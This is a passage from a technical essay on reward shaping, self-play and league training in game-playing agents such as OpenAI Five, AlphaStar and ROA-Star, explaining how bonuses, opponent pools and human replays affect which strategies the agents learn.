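However, a game can have several equilibria, and the theorem does not establish which one the players will learn. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, had already proved that the bonuses do not change the equilibria. They also showed in experiments that the bonuses change what agents try while learning, which can lead the group to a different equilibrium.

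The *stag hunt*, a standard example in game theory, shows why that matters. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare without seeing the other's choice. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone drops from 3 to 0.

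If the partner goes for the stag with probability p, hunting the stag earns 4p on average, which beats the certain 3 from hunting hare only when p is above 0.75. Suppose a designer who has mostly watched hare hunters adds a bonus of 0.5 for catching a hare. Hunting hare then earns 3.5, and the stag is worth hunting only when p is above 0.875. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hare are still equilibria, and hunting the stag together still earns more, but each hunter now needs to be more confident that the other will go for the stag.

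Suppose each hunter starts with a random probability of hunting the stag, from 0 to 100%. Without the bonus, both hunters start above the threshold in one pair out of 16. With the bonus, that falls to one in 64. Most of the remaining pairs have good reason to shift towards hare. If the bonus were larger than 1, hunting the stag together would no longer be an equilibrium.

A potential-based bonus cannot shift the threshold in this way, because in a game with a single decision it adds the same amount to both choices. It can still mislead the hunters while they learn, if the hunt has more than one step. Suppose each hunter first walks to the hare field or the forest, and the field has a potential of 0.5. A hunter that goes to the field gains 0.5 on arrival and loses it when the hunt ends. Until the hunter learns to expect this loss, it visits the field too often. Its partner, left alone in the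 forest, gives up on the stag before the first hunter's estimates are correct, so the first hunter then has no partner for the stag hunt.

The effect can also help agents, and Devlin and Kudenko point to two earlier projects in which potential-based bonuses made agents more likely to reach a better equilibrium. The result depends on whether the potential reflects good advice. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested such advice in RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated football exercise in which one side tries to keep the ball from the other. The bonuses encouraged players to keep their distance from teammates and take specific roles, much as a human coach might.

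In an arena game, a hero collecting gold in its own lane is hunting hare. Leaving the lane to attack a tower early is more like hunting the stag, since it works if several teammates come and wastes time if they do not. A bonus for gold makes staying in the lane more attractive to each hero.

Sharing rewards has the opposite effect. If the two hunters split everything they catch, a lone stag hunter and a hare hunter get 1.5 each, and hunting the stag is worthwhile once p is above 0.375. With the bonus for hare, the threshold is 0.4375. Both thresholds are half what they were without sharing. OpenAI's *team spirit* setting, which rose during training until heroes shared all rewards, may therefore have offset some of the gold bonus's effect, although heroes shared only a little early in training.

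Reaching a different equilibrium matters less in a contest between two players. Lu and colleagues note that in a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff. The agent is therefore no worse off against an equilibrium opponent, though it may be better or worse at punishing mistakes. The choice of equilibrium matters most within teams and in games with more than two players. An arena match is a two-sided contest, but five heroes that learn separately can get stuck on a plan that no single hero would gain by abandoning, even if the team would gain by abandoning it together.

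The theorem covers which strategies are best, but not how close a neural network gets to them. In two-player *Generals.io*, Straka and Schmid's agent with potential-based bonuses usually beat their earlier one. If the bonuses met the theorem's conditions, they did not change which strategies were best. The earlier agent had not reached an equilibrium, since no opponent could beat an equilibrium policy that often in an even game. Ritz and colleagues point out that, even without bonuses, there was no proof that methods combining Q-learning with deep networks find the best policy.

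### A gap between reward and winning

Researchers have rarely measured how far a shaped reward departs from winning in large games. OpenAI's best measurement came from the accident with the 128 zeroed numbers, which were left over from an abandoned experiment. OpenAI had briefly picked one of four team-spirit values at random for each game and given the network 128 learned numbers that identified the value. After dropping the idea, the team could not easily remove this input, so the network received the same 128 numbers in every game. They carried no information, and the network could have compensated for any change to them by adjusting other numbers.

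Yet setting them to zero made the agent win more often. Berner and colleagues also changed the numbers in other random directions, and every change made the agent worse. They do not know why setting them to zero helped when the other changes did not.

The improvement added little to the reward. A win is worth 5 points, and a loss is worth −5 after subtracting the enemies' rewards. Raising the win rate from 50% to 55% therefore adds half a point per game before discounting, the same as starting with a lead of 83 gold per hero. The shaped reward includes the points for winning, so either the other bonuses fell by a similar amount or the gain was too small to notice among the agent's other rewards.

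Berner and colleagues believe that training missed the improvement because the shaped reward barely changed, but they did not test this. They could have, for example, continued training the same agent on wins alone. Random variation between games might also have hidden such a small gain. They do not say whether the modified agent followed a different strategy or played the old one slightly better.

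## Why self-play settles on one way of playing

An agent can only learn about strategies that appear in its training games. In 80% of OpenAI Five's training games, a single network controlled all ten heroes, so it faced only strategies that it played itself.

Training repeats a short loop, which starts with the current policy playing both sides of many games at once. The reward function scores each hero, and the training algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than expected. The updated policy then replaces the old one on both sides. In OpenAI's system this happened about once a minute, so the opponent changed as fast as the agent.

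A policy wins half its games against an exact copy of itself, however strong or weak it is, so its win rate cannot be used to detect a weakness that both sides share. The agent loses reward for that weakness only when an opponent exploits it, and its only opponent is the same network, which would have to find the exploit by chance.

Suppose all ten heroes have learned to gather in the middle of the map and fight. A team that avoided the fight and attacked the outer towers might win. But a single hero that wanders off to try this leaves four teammates facing five enemies, so the attempt usually earns less reward than staying. The policy learns to send heroes off less often and gets better at group fights, which makes the next attempt even less rewarding. It also gets no practice at defending the outer towers.

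Self-play can also cycle between strategies. In the invented strategy game from the opening section, an early attack beats greedy expansion, expansion beats cautious defence, and defence beats the early attack. If the current policy always expands, training moves it towards attacking. Its copies then attack too, so it learns to defend, and then to expand again. The agent has only one plan at a time, although it appears to improve steadily because each version beats the one before.

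### What the older opponents were for

At OpenAI, Berner and colleagues had the agent play the remaining fifth of its games against older versions of itself to prevent *strategy collapse*. In strategy collapse, an agent loses the ability to play against many kinds of opponent because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its latest predecessor.

In the invented game, the agent still switches to defence when a fifth of its opponents are older versions. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a meeting of two identical plans 0. If the agent's copies all attack and the older versions all expand, an agent that always defends beats the copies and loses to the older versions, for an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An agent that always attacks averages only 0.2. More than a third of the opponents would have to be older versions to prevent the switch.

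But if the agent can scout before it commits, it can defend against attackers, attack expanders and score 1 on average. The older versions are useful mainly because they make scouting worthwhile. Without them, every opponent would attack, and scouting would not raise the agent's score.

OpenAI's system did not choose older versions evenly. Every ten iterations of training, it added the current version to the pool with a quality score q equal to the highest score there. It then picked version *i* with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ). Whenever the current agent beat version *i*, that version's score fell:

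qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N × pᵢ)

where N is the number of versions in the pool and η is 0.01. If the old version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by pᵢ makes up for the fact that some versions play rarely, so on average a version's score falls at a rate that depends only on how often it loses.

When a version's score is 3 points below another's, the system picks it about a twentieth as often. This leaves more training time for opponents that can still win, but the agent seldom meets a strategy it has already learned to beat. If the agent forgets how to beat an old version, that version's score does not rise, so it becomes a frequent opponent again only as the other scores fall.

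A more basic limit is that all the older versions come from the same training run, with largely the same rewards and shopping scripts. Playing them can preserve the agent's skill against strategies it used to play, but it can't teach the agent to handle a strategy that no version has played.

OpenAI Five's early record against people looks like a case of this. Berner and colleagues write that early in training the agent preferred large group fights to gathering resources, and fell far behind if the enemy team avoided early fights. The agent tended to win quickly or lose slowly. Their list of matches against human teams fits this pattern, since up to August 2018 the agent won seven games, none longer than 32 minutes, and lost five, all longer than 35.

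Early surrenders shortened most of those wins, and in one of the losses the audience had picked the agent's heroes. Still, two copies that both fight early give each other little practice against an opponent that avoids early fights. The agent later partly overcame this limitation, and in October 2018 it won two games that lasted more than 48 minutes.

### Five heroes in one lane

By June 2018, OpenAI's designers had noticed their agents gathering all five heroes in one lane and fighting any opponent who came. They thought the team was giving up too much in the other lanes, and judged the strategy to be a *local minimum*, a way of playing that no small change improves even though a very different one would do better.

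To fix this, OpenAI assigned each hero at random to some subset of the three lanes at the start of every training game, and gave the network the assignment as part of its input. A hero outside its assigned lanes lost 0.15 points a second, or 9 points a minute, which equals the listed penalty for nine deaths. According to OpenAI, the penalty stopped at a randomly chosen time in each game, so the agents also practised moving freely.

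The designers meant this penalty to make the agents explore, and it did not copy the human lane system, in which particular kinds of hero go to particular lanes. But it was based on a human belief about good play, that heroes should spread out over the map early on, and the designers added it after watching their agents do something else.

They may well have been right. A crowded team does not suffer much in self-play when the other team crowds too, but a human team would take the gold from the empty lanes. However, settling the question would take a match between a crowded team and an equally well-trained team that spread out, and Berner and colleagues report none. OpenAI also did not regard grouping as a mistake in itself. In its 2018 account, it listed pushing with all five heroes among the high-level strategies that the agents mastered with further training.

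Later, the designers compared training with and without the random lane assignments, and found that the assignments brought little benefit. There are at least two possible explanations. Agents without the penalty may have learned to spread out anyway, perhaps because the designers had randomised so much else, or they may have kept crowding, and crowding may have done less harm than the designers believed. Neither explanation would make crowding the better strategy. Berner and colleagues do not report where the heroes went in the run without the penalty, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

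The penalty did not get rid of the habit either. OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the annual *Dota 2* championship, in August 2018. The Wire's *Dota redux AI played complex video game against human pros and lost* describes OpenAI Five's heroes as reluctant to split up even when they had no need to stay together, which the human players exploited. The article adds that staying together may have suited the heroes, which an independent group had chosen.

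### The public test of April 2019

OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, on 13 April 2019. Five days later, OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against it. OpenAI (2019) presented this as a way to find out how far people could exploit the agent. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one agent, but not whether they could also beat OpenAI Five.

Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. The agent's 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

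One team took more than a fifth of the human wins by either published count, which suggests that it had a method it could repeat. Du and colleagues put its total at nine, while Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) and GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* both put it at ten. The published figures are also not quite consistent with one another. Engadget reports that three other teams won three games in a row, which would leave 23 wins for the remaining 25 teams, so the sources may have counted teams differently.

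The evidence for how the teams won is weaker. Du and colleagues say that teams won by avoiding fights and pushing the outer lanes, but they cite only a Reddit discussion. OpenAI's announcement came out before the test and contains no results, and Berner and colleagues give the totals without describing how the winning teams played. The account is second-hand, but it is believable because it matches the weakness against fight-avoiding opponents that OpenAI had seen earlier in training.

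Not every team that beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bots did so by avoiding fights. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, in a 45-minute game with a kill score of 34 to 24. The two sides together averaged more than one kill a minute.

Most teams could not use the winning methods, whatever they were. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that players had pooled their knowledge of the agent's weaknesses but nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed opponents. The 115 players who beat the agent had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, above the 5,500 that OpenAI had put at the 99th percentile the year before.

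Unexpected play was not enough on its own to beat the agent. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG opened with an unorthodox line-up meant to exploit the agent's perceived weaknesses. OG played Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, in the middle lane and used another hero to cut off the agent's soldiers on their way to the front. The game was close at first, but the agent won the team fights that followed.

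### Departures from human custom

OpenAI Five was trained with a reward based on human play, but it did not simply reproduce human conventions. Its ratings of the heroes are one example. The agent learned to predict its chance of winning, and OpenAI computed this prediction for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams from its 17 heroes. A drafting program then used the results to pick heroes. It rated a hero called Sniper highly, as people do, but gave Earthshaker a low rating, contrary to the usual human opinion.

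The agent had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, one of Earthshaker's abilities, so teams with Earthshaker did worse in the training games. These results did not show that humans had misjudged the hero. Estimates from self-play measure how well the agent plays a hero, which may be far from how good the hero could be.

The same problem arose when OG picked the hero Riki, which the drafting program rated as the best choice available. Berner and colleagues note that people and OpenAI Five play Riki very differently, but they do not say how. The program's estimate came from games in which copies of the agent played Riki, so it was not really an estimate of how Riki would do when OG played it.

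Giving support heroes gold early is a better candidate for a useful departure from human play. OpenAI explained in 2018 that it let the team's damage peak sooner, so the agents could win fights early and finish the game fast. By the end of training, though, the agent concentrated resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. It had divided resources in two different ways under almost the same list of bonuses, although OpenAI also lengthened the agent's time horizon and increased reward sharing in between.

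The final agent also moved heroes between lanes far more than people do. Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019) examined the replays of the two games against OG. The agent's heroes began looking for chances to attack in other lanes once they reached level 3, including both supports and the heroes that a team normally protects and enriches. Dotabuff thought this made sense in theory. When one of two heroes leaves a shared lane, the other still collects the experience there, and a kill elsewhere is almost certain to be worth more than the teleport scroll used to get there.

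OpenAI's agent played in a way that humans avoid, even though its designers had penalised heroes in training for leaving their lanes. Its play reflected a trade-off in gold and experience, which are both on OpenAI's reward list. A reward built from human measures of success can thus lead to such play, because the agent pursues those measures without the human habits that usually go with them.

People learn from the agents, which complicates any comparison with human custom. The professional commentator Blitz told OpenAI that its one-against-one agent had changed how people approached that form of the game, and that everyone had sped up to match it. Records of human play from after 2017 would therefore make the agent look more conventional than it was.

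Human players also developed their customs in a game with 117 heroes, while OpenAI Five's matches allowed only 17. In a forum thread started by gwern, a commenter wrote that the usual answer to an early group push is *split pushing*, in which highly mobile heroes slip past the enemy team to take undefended towers. The heroes best suited to this were not among the 17. If the commenter is right, frequent group pushes may simply have been a good strategy for the reduced game.

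### Separating the possible causes

Du and colleagues attribute self-play agents' single strategy to the reward, but training against copies of themselves, too little exploration, scripted decisions and a small choice of heroes could each have the same effect. Separating these causes requires training runs that differ in only one of them, along with a record of how each agent plays. OpenAI ran several comparisons that changed one factor at a time, but almost always measured only how strong the agents were or how fast they learned.

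| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | What OpenAI ran |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses in the reward | Train with and without them | Small runs with a win-only reward, which measured skill |
| Opponents that are copies | Keep the reward and change the opponents | Always 20% older versions in the main runs |
| Too little exploration | Change only the amount of randomness | Runs with more and less random actions, and with and without lane assignments, which measured skill |
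| Scripted decisions | Hand them to the agent one at a time | Gave the agent some decisions, but never the choice of items |
| Few heroes | Train with a larger pool | Short runs with up to 80 heroes, which measured learning speed |

The win-only run in *Dota 2* comes closest to testing the bonuses. Berner and colleagues watched its games and thought the agent was less effective early on but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. So agents can learn to fight as a group without a bonus for gold or kills. It is unknown whether this agent had more strategies than the usual one.

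The bonuses are also a poor explanation for the weakness that Du and colleagues describe. Taking one of the outermost towers earned every hero on the team 2.25 points, the same as gaining 375 gold. Since OpenAI subtracted the enemies' average reward, losing one lowered every hero's reward by the same amount. The agents therefore had good reason both to attack the outer lanes and to defend them. If the agents defended those lanes badly, a lack of practice against teams that attacked there is at least as likely a cause as the bonuses.

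Self-play can narrow an agent's play even without bonuses, as it did with the *Generals.io* agent that became too aggressive when trained on wins alone. Bonuses may still do harm in a longer game. Changing the opponents while keeping the reward would be a cleaner test of self-play's effect. League training, in which some agents learn specifically to beat others, is one way to do this.

There is better evidence for limited exploration as an explanation. OpenAI's first one-against-one agent, in March 2017, could beat scripted opponents but struggled against people. OpenAI then randomised properties such as health and speed during training, and the agent began to beat people. Later, when a test player was consistently beating the agent, OpenAI increased the randomisation and the player started to lose. OpenAI does not say that everything else stayed the same, but its remedy was more varied training,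 and it does not mention a new reward.

The policy's own random choices help less with finding new strategies. Berner and colleagues added a training bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's actions are. A moderate bonus gave the fastest learning, while a large one made the actions too random. But OpenAI Five made 7.5 decisions a second, so a 13-second walk to another lane takes about 100 decisions. A hero that continues with probability 0.9 at each decision would complete the walk without interruption about once in 38,000 attempts, and a new team strategy might need several heroes to do this together.

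OpenAI saw its agents give up on valuable options in this way. Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, drops the Aegis when killed. Early agents were too weak to kill him, so they learned never to approach him and would have kept avoiding him after they became strong enough. OpenAI randomized his health in training games, sometimes setting it close to zero, so that the agents could discover the value of killing him. New actions caused a similar problem, because an agent might quickly learn never to use one and miss the few situations in which it helped.

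Scripting one decision can affect the rest of an agent's strategy. When OpenAI first let the agent decide on *buyback*, paying gold to revive a dead hero at once, it chose worse than the old script had. Its teammates and opponents were copies that misused buyback too, so the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to such games and lost skill. OpenAI then introduced the change gradually. A script for buying items could shape the agent's strategy just as widely, but nobody has trained an OpenAI Five that chooses its own items.

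In *The International 2018 results*, OpenAI responded to its defeats by calling for more training, bug fixes and the removal of the last scripted logic. It did not blame the reward. OpenAI won in 2019 with some scripts still in place and eight times as much training, which it considered the major change. So part of what looked like a fixed strategic weakness in 2018 was probably due to incomplete training.

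The order in which an agent meets the parts of a game can also matter, and a useful option may disappear from its play because of when it was introduced. OpenAI Five learned to cope with the Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and that enemies can pick up. Rerun, OpenAI's second agent, had the item from the beginning and got worse at the game as its heroes began to use it, but resumed improving once OpenAI banned it. Berner and colleagues suspect that OpenAI Five avoided the problem because it first met the Rapier after its heroes had begun to share all rewards.

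As Rerun trained, its predictions of who was winning the first game against OG converged on those of OpenAI Five, even though the two had learned from separate sets of games. This suggests that their shared reward, scripts and method of self-play, rather than chance, led both to evaluate the game in much the same way. It doesn't show which of those three was responsible.

Four training runs could do much to answer the question. Two would use the full bonuses and two a win-only reward. Within each pair, one agent would face only its own past and present versions, while the other would also face opponents trained to play differently. Researchers could then compare how much each agent's play changed with its line-up and opponents, and how easily a newly trained opponent could beat it.

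Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. Four runs of that size would need 600, compared with the 770 that OpenAI Five had used by the time it beat OG. The actual total would be higher, because agents learn more slowly when rewarded only for winning and the extra opponents need training too, so a smaller game would be more practical to start with.

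## Tying agents to records of human games

A self-play agent practises only against strategies that some version of it plays. Recorded human games contain many other strategies, and several teams have brought them into training by rewarding agents for play that resembles the records. Even for an agent that already copies human convention, such a reward can either narrow or widen its strategy, depending on which human play the designer rewards.

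Suppose in a collection of *StarCraft II* replays, 70% of players expand their economy first, 25% attack early, and 5% secretly build near the enemy's base. A designer who rewards the agent for doing what players usually do will get an agent that expands. If the designer instead picks a replay at random before every training game and rewards the agent for following it, the agent has to learn all three openings. It also has to learn to beat them, because it plays against copies of itself that follow their own replays.

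### A new build order for every game

DeepMind used random targets of this kind to train AlphaStar, which in 2019 became the first agent to reach Grandmaster, the top league of *StarCraft II*. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why they needed human games. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units plays worse when it first builds aircraft, because it doesn't know how to use them. To discover that aircraft are worthwhile, it would have to happen on a sequence of thousands of steps that builds them and uses them well.

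They therefore started with imitation, training a network to predict players' actions in 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players. They summarised each player's strategy in a statistic called *z*, which lists the first 20 buildings and units in the order the player made them, and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. The network received *z* along with the state of the game, so it could learn which actions belong to which plan. Imitation alone, including some extra training on strong players' wins, produced an agent rated above 84% of human players.

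In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, AlphaStar earned 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting. The main agents also earned *pseudo-rewards* for following a z drawn at random from the human games. One depended on the edit distance between the target build order and the agent's own, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Another counted mismatches in the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. Each type of pseudo-reward was active only 25% of the time, and in some games the agent received no z and chose its own plan.

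AlphaStar's training also penalized it whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy. Because the penalty compares probabilities, it discourages an agent from always taking the most common human action. If human players attack in a quarter of similar positions, an agent that never attacks is also penalized.

### What the human games added

DeepMind measured the effect of the human data in shorter training runs, using one map and one of the game's three factions (Protoss, Terran and Zerg). The agent in the first row below learned without any human data, and each later row adds something to the row above it.

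| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1020 |
| Penalty for straying from the imitation policy | 1400 |
| Random z and its pseudo-rewards | 1540 |

The game's built-in Very Easy opponent rates 418 on this scale, so the agent without human data had barely learned to play. The penalty added 380 points, and z added another 140. An agent with a 380-point lead would be expected to win about 83% of games, and one with a 140-point lead about 64%.

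These runs lasted 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of what each main agent took in the full training. An agent without human data might have improved considerably with more time. The test opponents also favoured agents trained on human games. Seventeen of them specialised in hand-picked human strategies, and the rest came from DeepMind's full training, in which every agent started by imitating human play. The ratings are good evidence that human data helps an agent cope with human strategies, but they don't show whether it makes the agent more likely to find better ones.

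### A league of opponents

AlphaStar's opponents came from a *league*, a growing collection of current agents and saved copies. Besides the main agents, DeepMind trained two kinds of *exploiter*. Main exploiters learned to beat the current main agents, while league exploiters searched for strategies that beat everyone in the league. DeepMind periodically reset both kinds to the imitation policy so they could develop strategies that the main agents had abandoned.

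A main agent spent 35% of its games on ordinary self-play and 50% against past members of the league. Most of the remaining games were against old main agents it could no longer beat and past main exploiters. The system chose past members with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly the system favours difficult ones. With p = 1, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. If the agent forgets how to beat an old opponent, x falls and that opponent soon returns. OpenAI's system was slower to react, since an old version's score never rose.

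In the short runs, main agents alone rated 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. DeepMind also scored each league by how well the best mixture of its agents did against other leagues' mixtures. That score rose from 6% to 35% with main exploiters, and to 62% once league exploiters were added.

The exploiters were far more specialised than the main agents. Across the league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with at least one exploiter in each. They found only about 200 cycles made up entirely of main agents. The main agents mostly improved steadily, and the exploiters used unusual strategies that the main agents had to withstand.

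In public matches, AlphaStar played without a z and rated above 99.8% of ranked players. But its opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so they could not study it over repeated games. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these matches therefore do not directly measure how exploitable it was.

### When agents stop following the records

Tencent's attempt to reproduce the method on a smaller scale went less well. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained agents only for Zerg-versus-Zerg matches on one map, using a league like AlphaStar's with one main agent and four exploiters. Within five days, the whole league had gradually narrowed to five unit types (Zerglings, Roaches, Banelings, Queens and Ravagers).

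The z statistic also lost most of its influence as training went on. The agent's build orders moved further from the human ones, despite the pseudo-rewards and a penalty, applied only in the first four minutes of a game, for departing from the imitation policy. By the end, giving the main agent a different z hardly changed its strategy.

Han and colleagues tried keeping the pseudo-rewards on all the time. Over two days of training, the agent's build orders stayed about as close to the human ones as before, but it improved much more slowly, so they went back to the 25% setting. The test was short and used a simpler choice of opponents, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the constant rewards slow learning. Still, it suggests that following human plans can conflict with learning to win, because an agent rewarded for completing an assigned plan has less incentive to drop it when losing.

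To address this, Han and colleagues made the opponents more varied. They made six versions of the imitation policy by training it further on replays that featured a particular unit or tactic, such as Mutalisks (a flying unit) or a rush with workers. Some exploiters then started from these versions. The team also wrote rules for a few critical situations. For example, an agent that had seen the enemy's air force would prepare to make Hydralisks, which are good against flying units. The new league used a much wider range of units.

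The main agent also began to adapt to its opponent. Without any z, it made many Hydralisks against Mutalisks, and more Overseers, which can detect hidden units, against Lurkers, which attack from underground. This variety is probably more useful than following a randomly assigned plan, because the agent chooses its strategy to suit the opponent.

AlphaStar may have narrowed in the same way. Han and colleagues examined its games against people and found that its Zerg agent made only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens against other Zerg players. It used a few other units against the other races. They suggest that either the agent had trouble exploring in Zerg-against-Zerg matches or the best strategy there needs little variety. The replays are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they contain no stronger alternative.

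*StarCraft Commander* had a similar problem with z. Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) rewarded a Terran agent for following randomly drawn human strategies and found that it followed them only partly. It won between 35% and 65% of games against the same agent playing freely, depending on which strategy z specified. A wide choice of human strategies therefore includes some that are bad, or at least some that the agent plays badly.

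Wang and colleagues used these differences by copying the current main agent and training the copy with rewards for one z or a small set of them, a method they call *agent branching*. This helped with the reaper rush, an early attack that human players often use. Exploiters rewarded only for winning struggled to discover the rush and execute it well. Once exploiters had learned it with guidance from human games, the main agent learned to defend against it.

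### Giving rare strategies equal practice

If a system draws replays at random, the agent still spends most of its practice on common strategies. In the invented collection, it would follow the hidden-building plan in one game out of 20. A designer can correct this by grouping similar replays and drawing equally from each group, which would raise the plan's share to a third.

Tencent's later agent, ROA-Star, used this approach. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues grouped 120,938 replays of matches between Protoss players by build order, then sampled equally from the groups to get 193 strategies. They did not compare this set with one drawn in proportion to popularity, so it is unclear how much the equal sampling contributed.

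They also directed the exploiters towards particular strategies in the set. One type practised the strategies the main agent won with most often, refining them to expose small errors in its play. Another practised the strategies the main agent followed least accurately, which it had probably neglected.

It was difficult to reward an agent for following a rare strategy, because the agent could collect much of AlphaStar's pseudo-reward by making the common units on the target list and skipping the critical ones. The agent therefore learned what the rare strategy had in common with ordinary ones. For example, a build order for a surprise air attack contains many ordinary items, but the attack fails without the building that produces the aircraft.

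Huang and colleagues changed the reward so that the agent earned credit for each correct item only until its first mistake. They also trained it directly towards the item it should have built at that point. On six neglected build orders, agents trained with the old reward never completed the list correctly up to the last item. With the new method, agents that got the earlier items right also got the last one right between 50% and 80% of the time.

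### A reward for scouting

ROA-Star also has a hand-made reward for scouting, something missing from OpenAI Five's list of rewards. Huang and colleagues first trained a model on human replays to predict what the opponent was building, using only what the agent could see. The model's error is

H = −Σ yᵢ ln Pᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for each correct answer and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢ is the probability the model gave that answer. Every 30 seconds, the agent earned the largest fall in H during that period, or nothing if H did not fall.

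Suppose the opponent has secretly built an aircraft factory. Before scouting, the model assigns this a 20% probability, so its error is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The agent sends a unit to look, and the model's estimate rises to 80%, which reduces the error to 0.22. The agent's reward is the reduction in error, 1.39.

The scouting reward is another bonus for a human habit, since good players scout. Unlike a bonus for gold, it doesn't favour one plan over another, and information about the opponent makes it easier to choose between plans. Adding the prediction model and the scouting reward to a copy of AlphaStar raised its win rate against one Stalker-based strategy from 22% to 52%, and against three other strategies by 6 to 10 percentage points. The agent also received the model's summary of the opponent as input, so these gains cannot be credited to the reward alone.

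Huang and colleagues' scouting reward never subtracts points when the prediction error rises, because predictions naturally get harder as a game goes on. In theory, an agent could therefore earn extra reward by letting its information go stale and scouting again. The prediction model also stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so it might make poor guesses about a strategy that people never play.

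After ten days of training, ROA-Star's main agent won at least 44% of its games against each agent in its own league and in the team's reproduction of AlphaStar, which had the same computing resources. The reproduction's main agent won only 1% against its toughest opponent. On a measure of how much the exploiters differed from one another, ROA-Star scored 0.229 and the reproduction 0.002. These results compare ROA-Star with a briefly trained reproduction, not with DeepMind's original agent.

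In a more demanding test, three professional players each played the final ROA-Star 20 times, with breaks to study replays and plan. ROA-Star led each of them at first, but its win rate dropped as they learned how it played. They found ways to beat it, but none worked every time, and it finished with 10 wins against Jieshi, 12 against Cyan and 10 against MacSed.

### Goals from expert matches

A build order describes strategy less well in an arena game, where much depends on where heroes go and who collects what. Arena games also have far more starting conditions to cover. Du and colleagues calculate that 40 heroes allow about 214 billion pairings of two teams. They thought AlphaStar's league would take too many resources for *Honor of Kings* and looked for a way to use human games that needed fewer.

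They attributed the standard agent's fixed plan of farming first and fighting later to its "single value system", meaning that every match used the same rewards, whatever the line-up. They kept those rewards and added one whose target changed during each match.

To choose the targets, Du and colleagues trained a network on replays from the top 1% of players. Given the current situation and both teams' heroes, the network predicts a player's position and resources about 30 seconds later. They call this prediction a *macro-goal*. Its 64 numbers cover the regions of the map, towers, monsters, the division of gold and other resources. At regular intervals during training, the system draws a macro-goal at random from the network's predictions, so a plan that experts choose only sometimes still comes up.

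If g is the goal and f(s) describes the current situation s in the same terms, then moving to a new situation s′ earns the agent

|f(s) − g| − |f(s′) − g|

The agent gains reward when it moves closer to the goal and loses the same amount when it moves away. It still earns the ordinary rewards and decides for itself how to move and fight. Du and colleagues wanted it to learn experts' plans without copying their clumsy execution.

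While the goal stays the same, these rewards work like potential-based shaping. A hero that moves six units towards its goal and then six units back earns no net reward. But the rewards no longer cancel when the goal changes. If the hero moves six units to its goal, and the next goal is back where it started, it earns 6 points on the way there and another 6 on the way back. An exact potential-based reward would have deducted 6 points when the new goal appeared, because the hero was then six units from its target. Without that deduction, the added reward can change which strategy is best for the agent, and in this case the designers wanted it to.

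The method made the agent stronger and more varied. It rated above the standard agent in tests across 102 heroes, with random line-ups and 400 games for each pair of agents. It scored 1.76 on the index of how clearly play differs between line-ups, much closer to the human players' score than to the standard agent's.

Du and colleagues also ran 1,000 matches with the same line-up, opponent and starting position. They measured the entropy of the broad situations the agent encountered, which would be zero if every match went the same way. The standard agent scored 0.014 and the new one 0.408. Some of this variety comes from drawing goals at random, so it does not show that the agent was adapting to its opponent.

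The early raid on the enemy's monsters is the clearest case of a recovered human strategy. In the first two minutes, human players took an average of 0.56 monster resources from the enemy's side of the map. The standard agent took none, while the new agent took 0.66 and also collected more than people did on its own side. An agent trained to imitate experts' individual actions took 0.06, probably because the raid requires longer-term planning than an agent can learn by copying one action at a time.

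The new agent learned varied strategies while still earning the old rewards, so those rewards did not rule out variety. Du and colleagues assume that human strategies together cover nearly all the useful ones. They could not test this assumption with goals drawn only from human matches.

### When other players expect convention

Human convention can be valuable in itself when an agent has to cooperate with people. *Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at the same time, and units often need support from another player's units to succeed. In the *no-press* version, players cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

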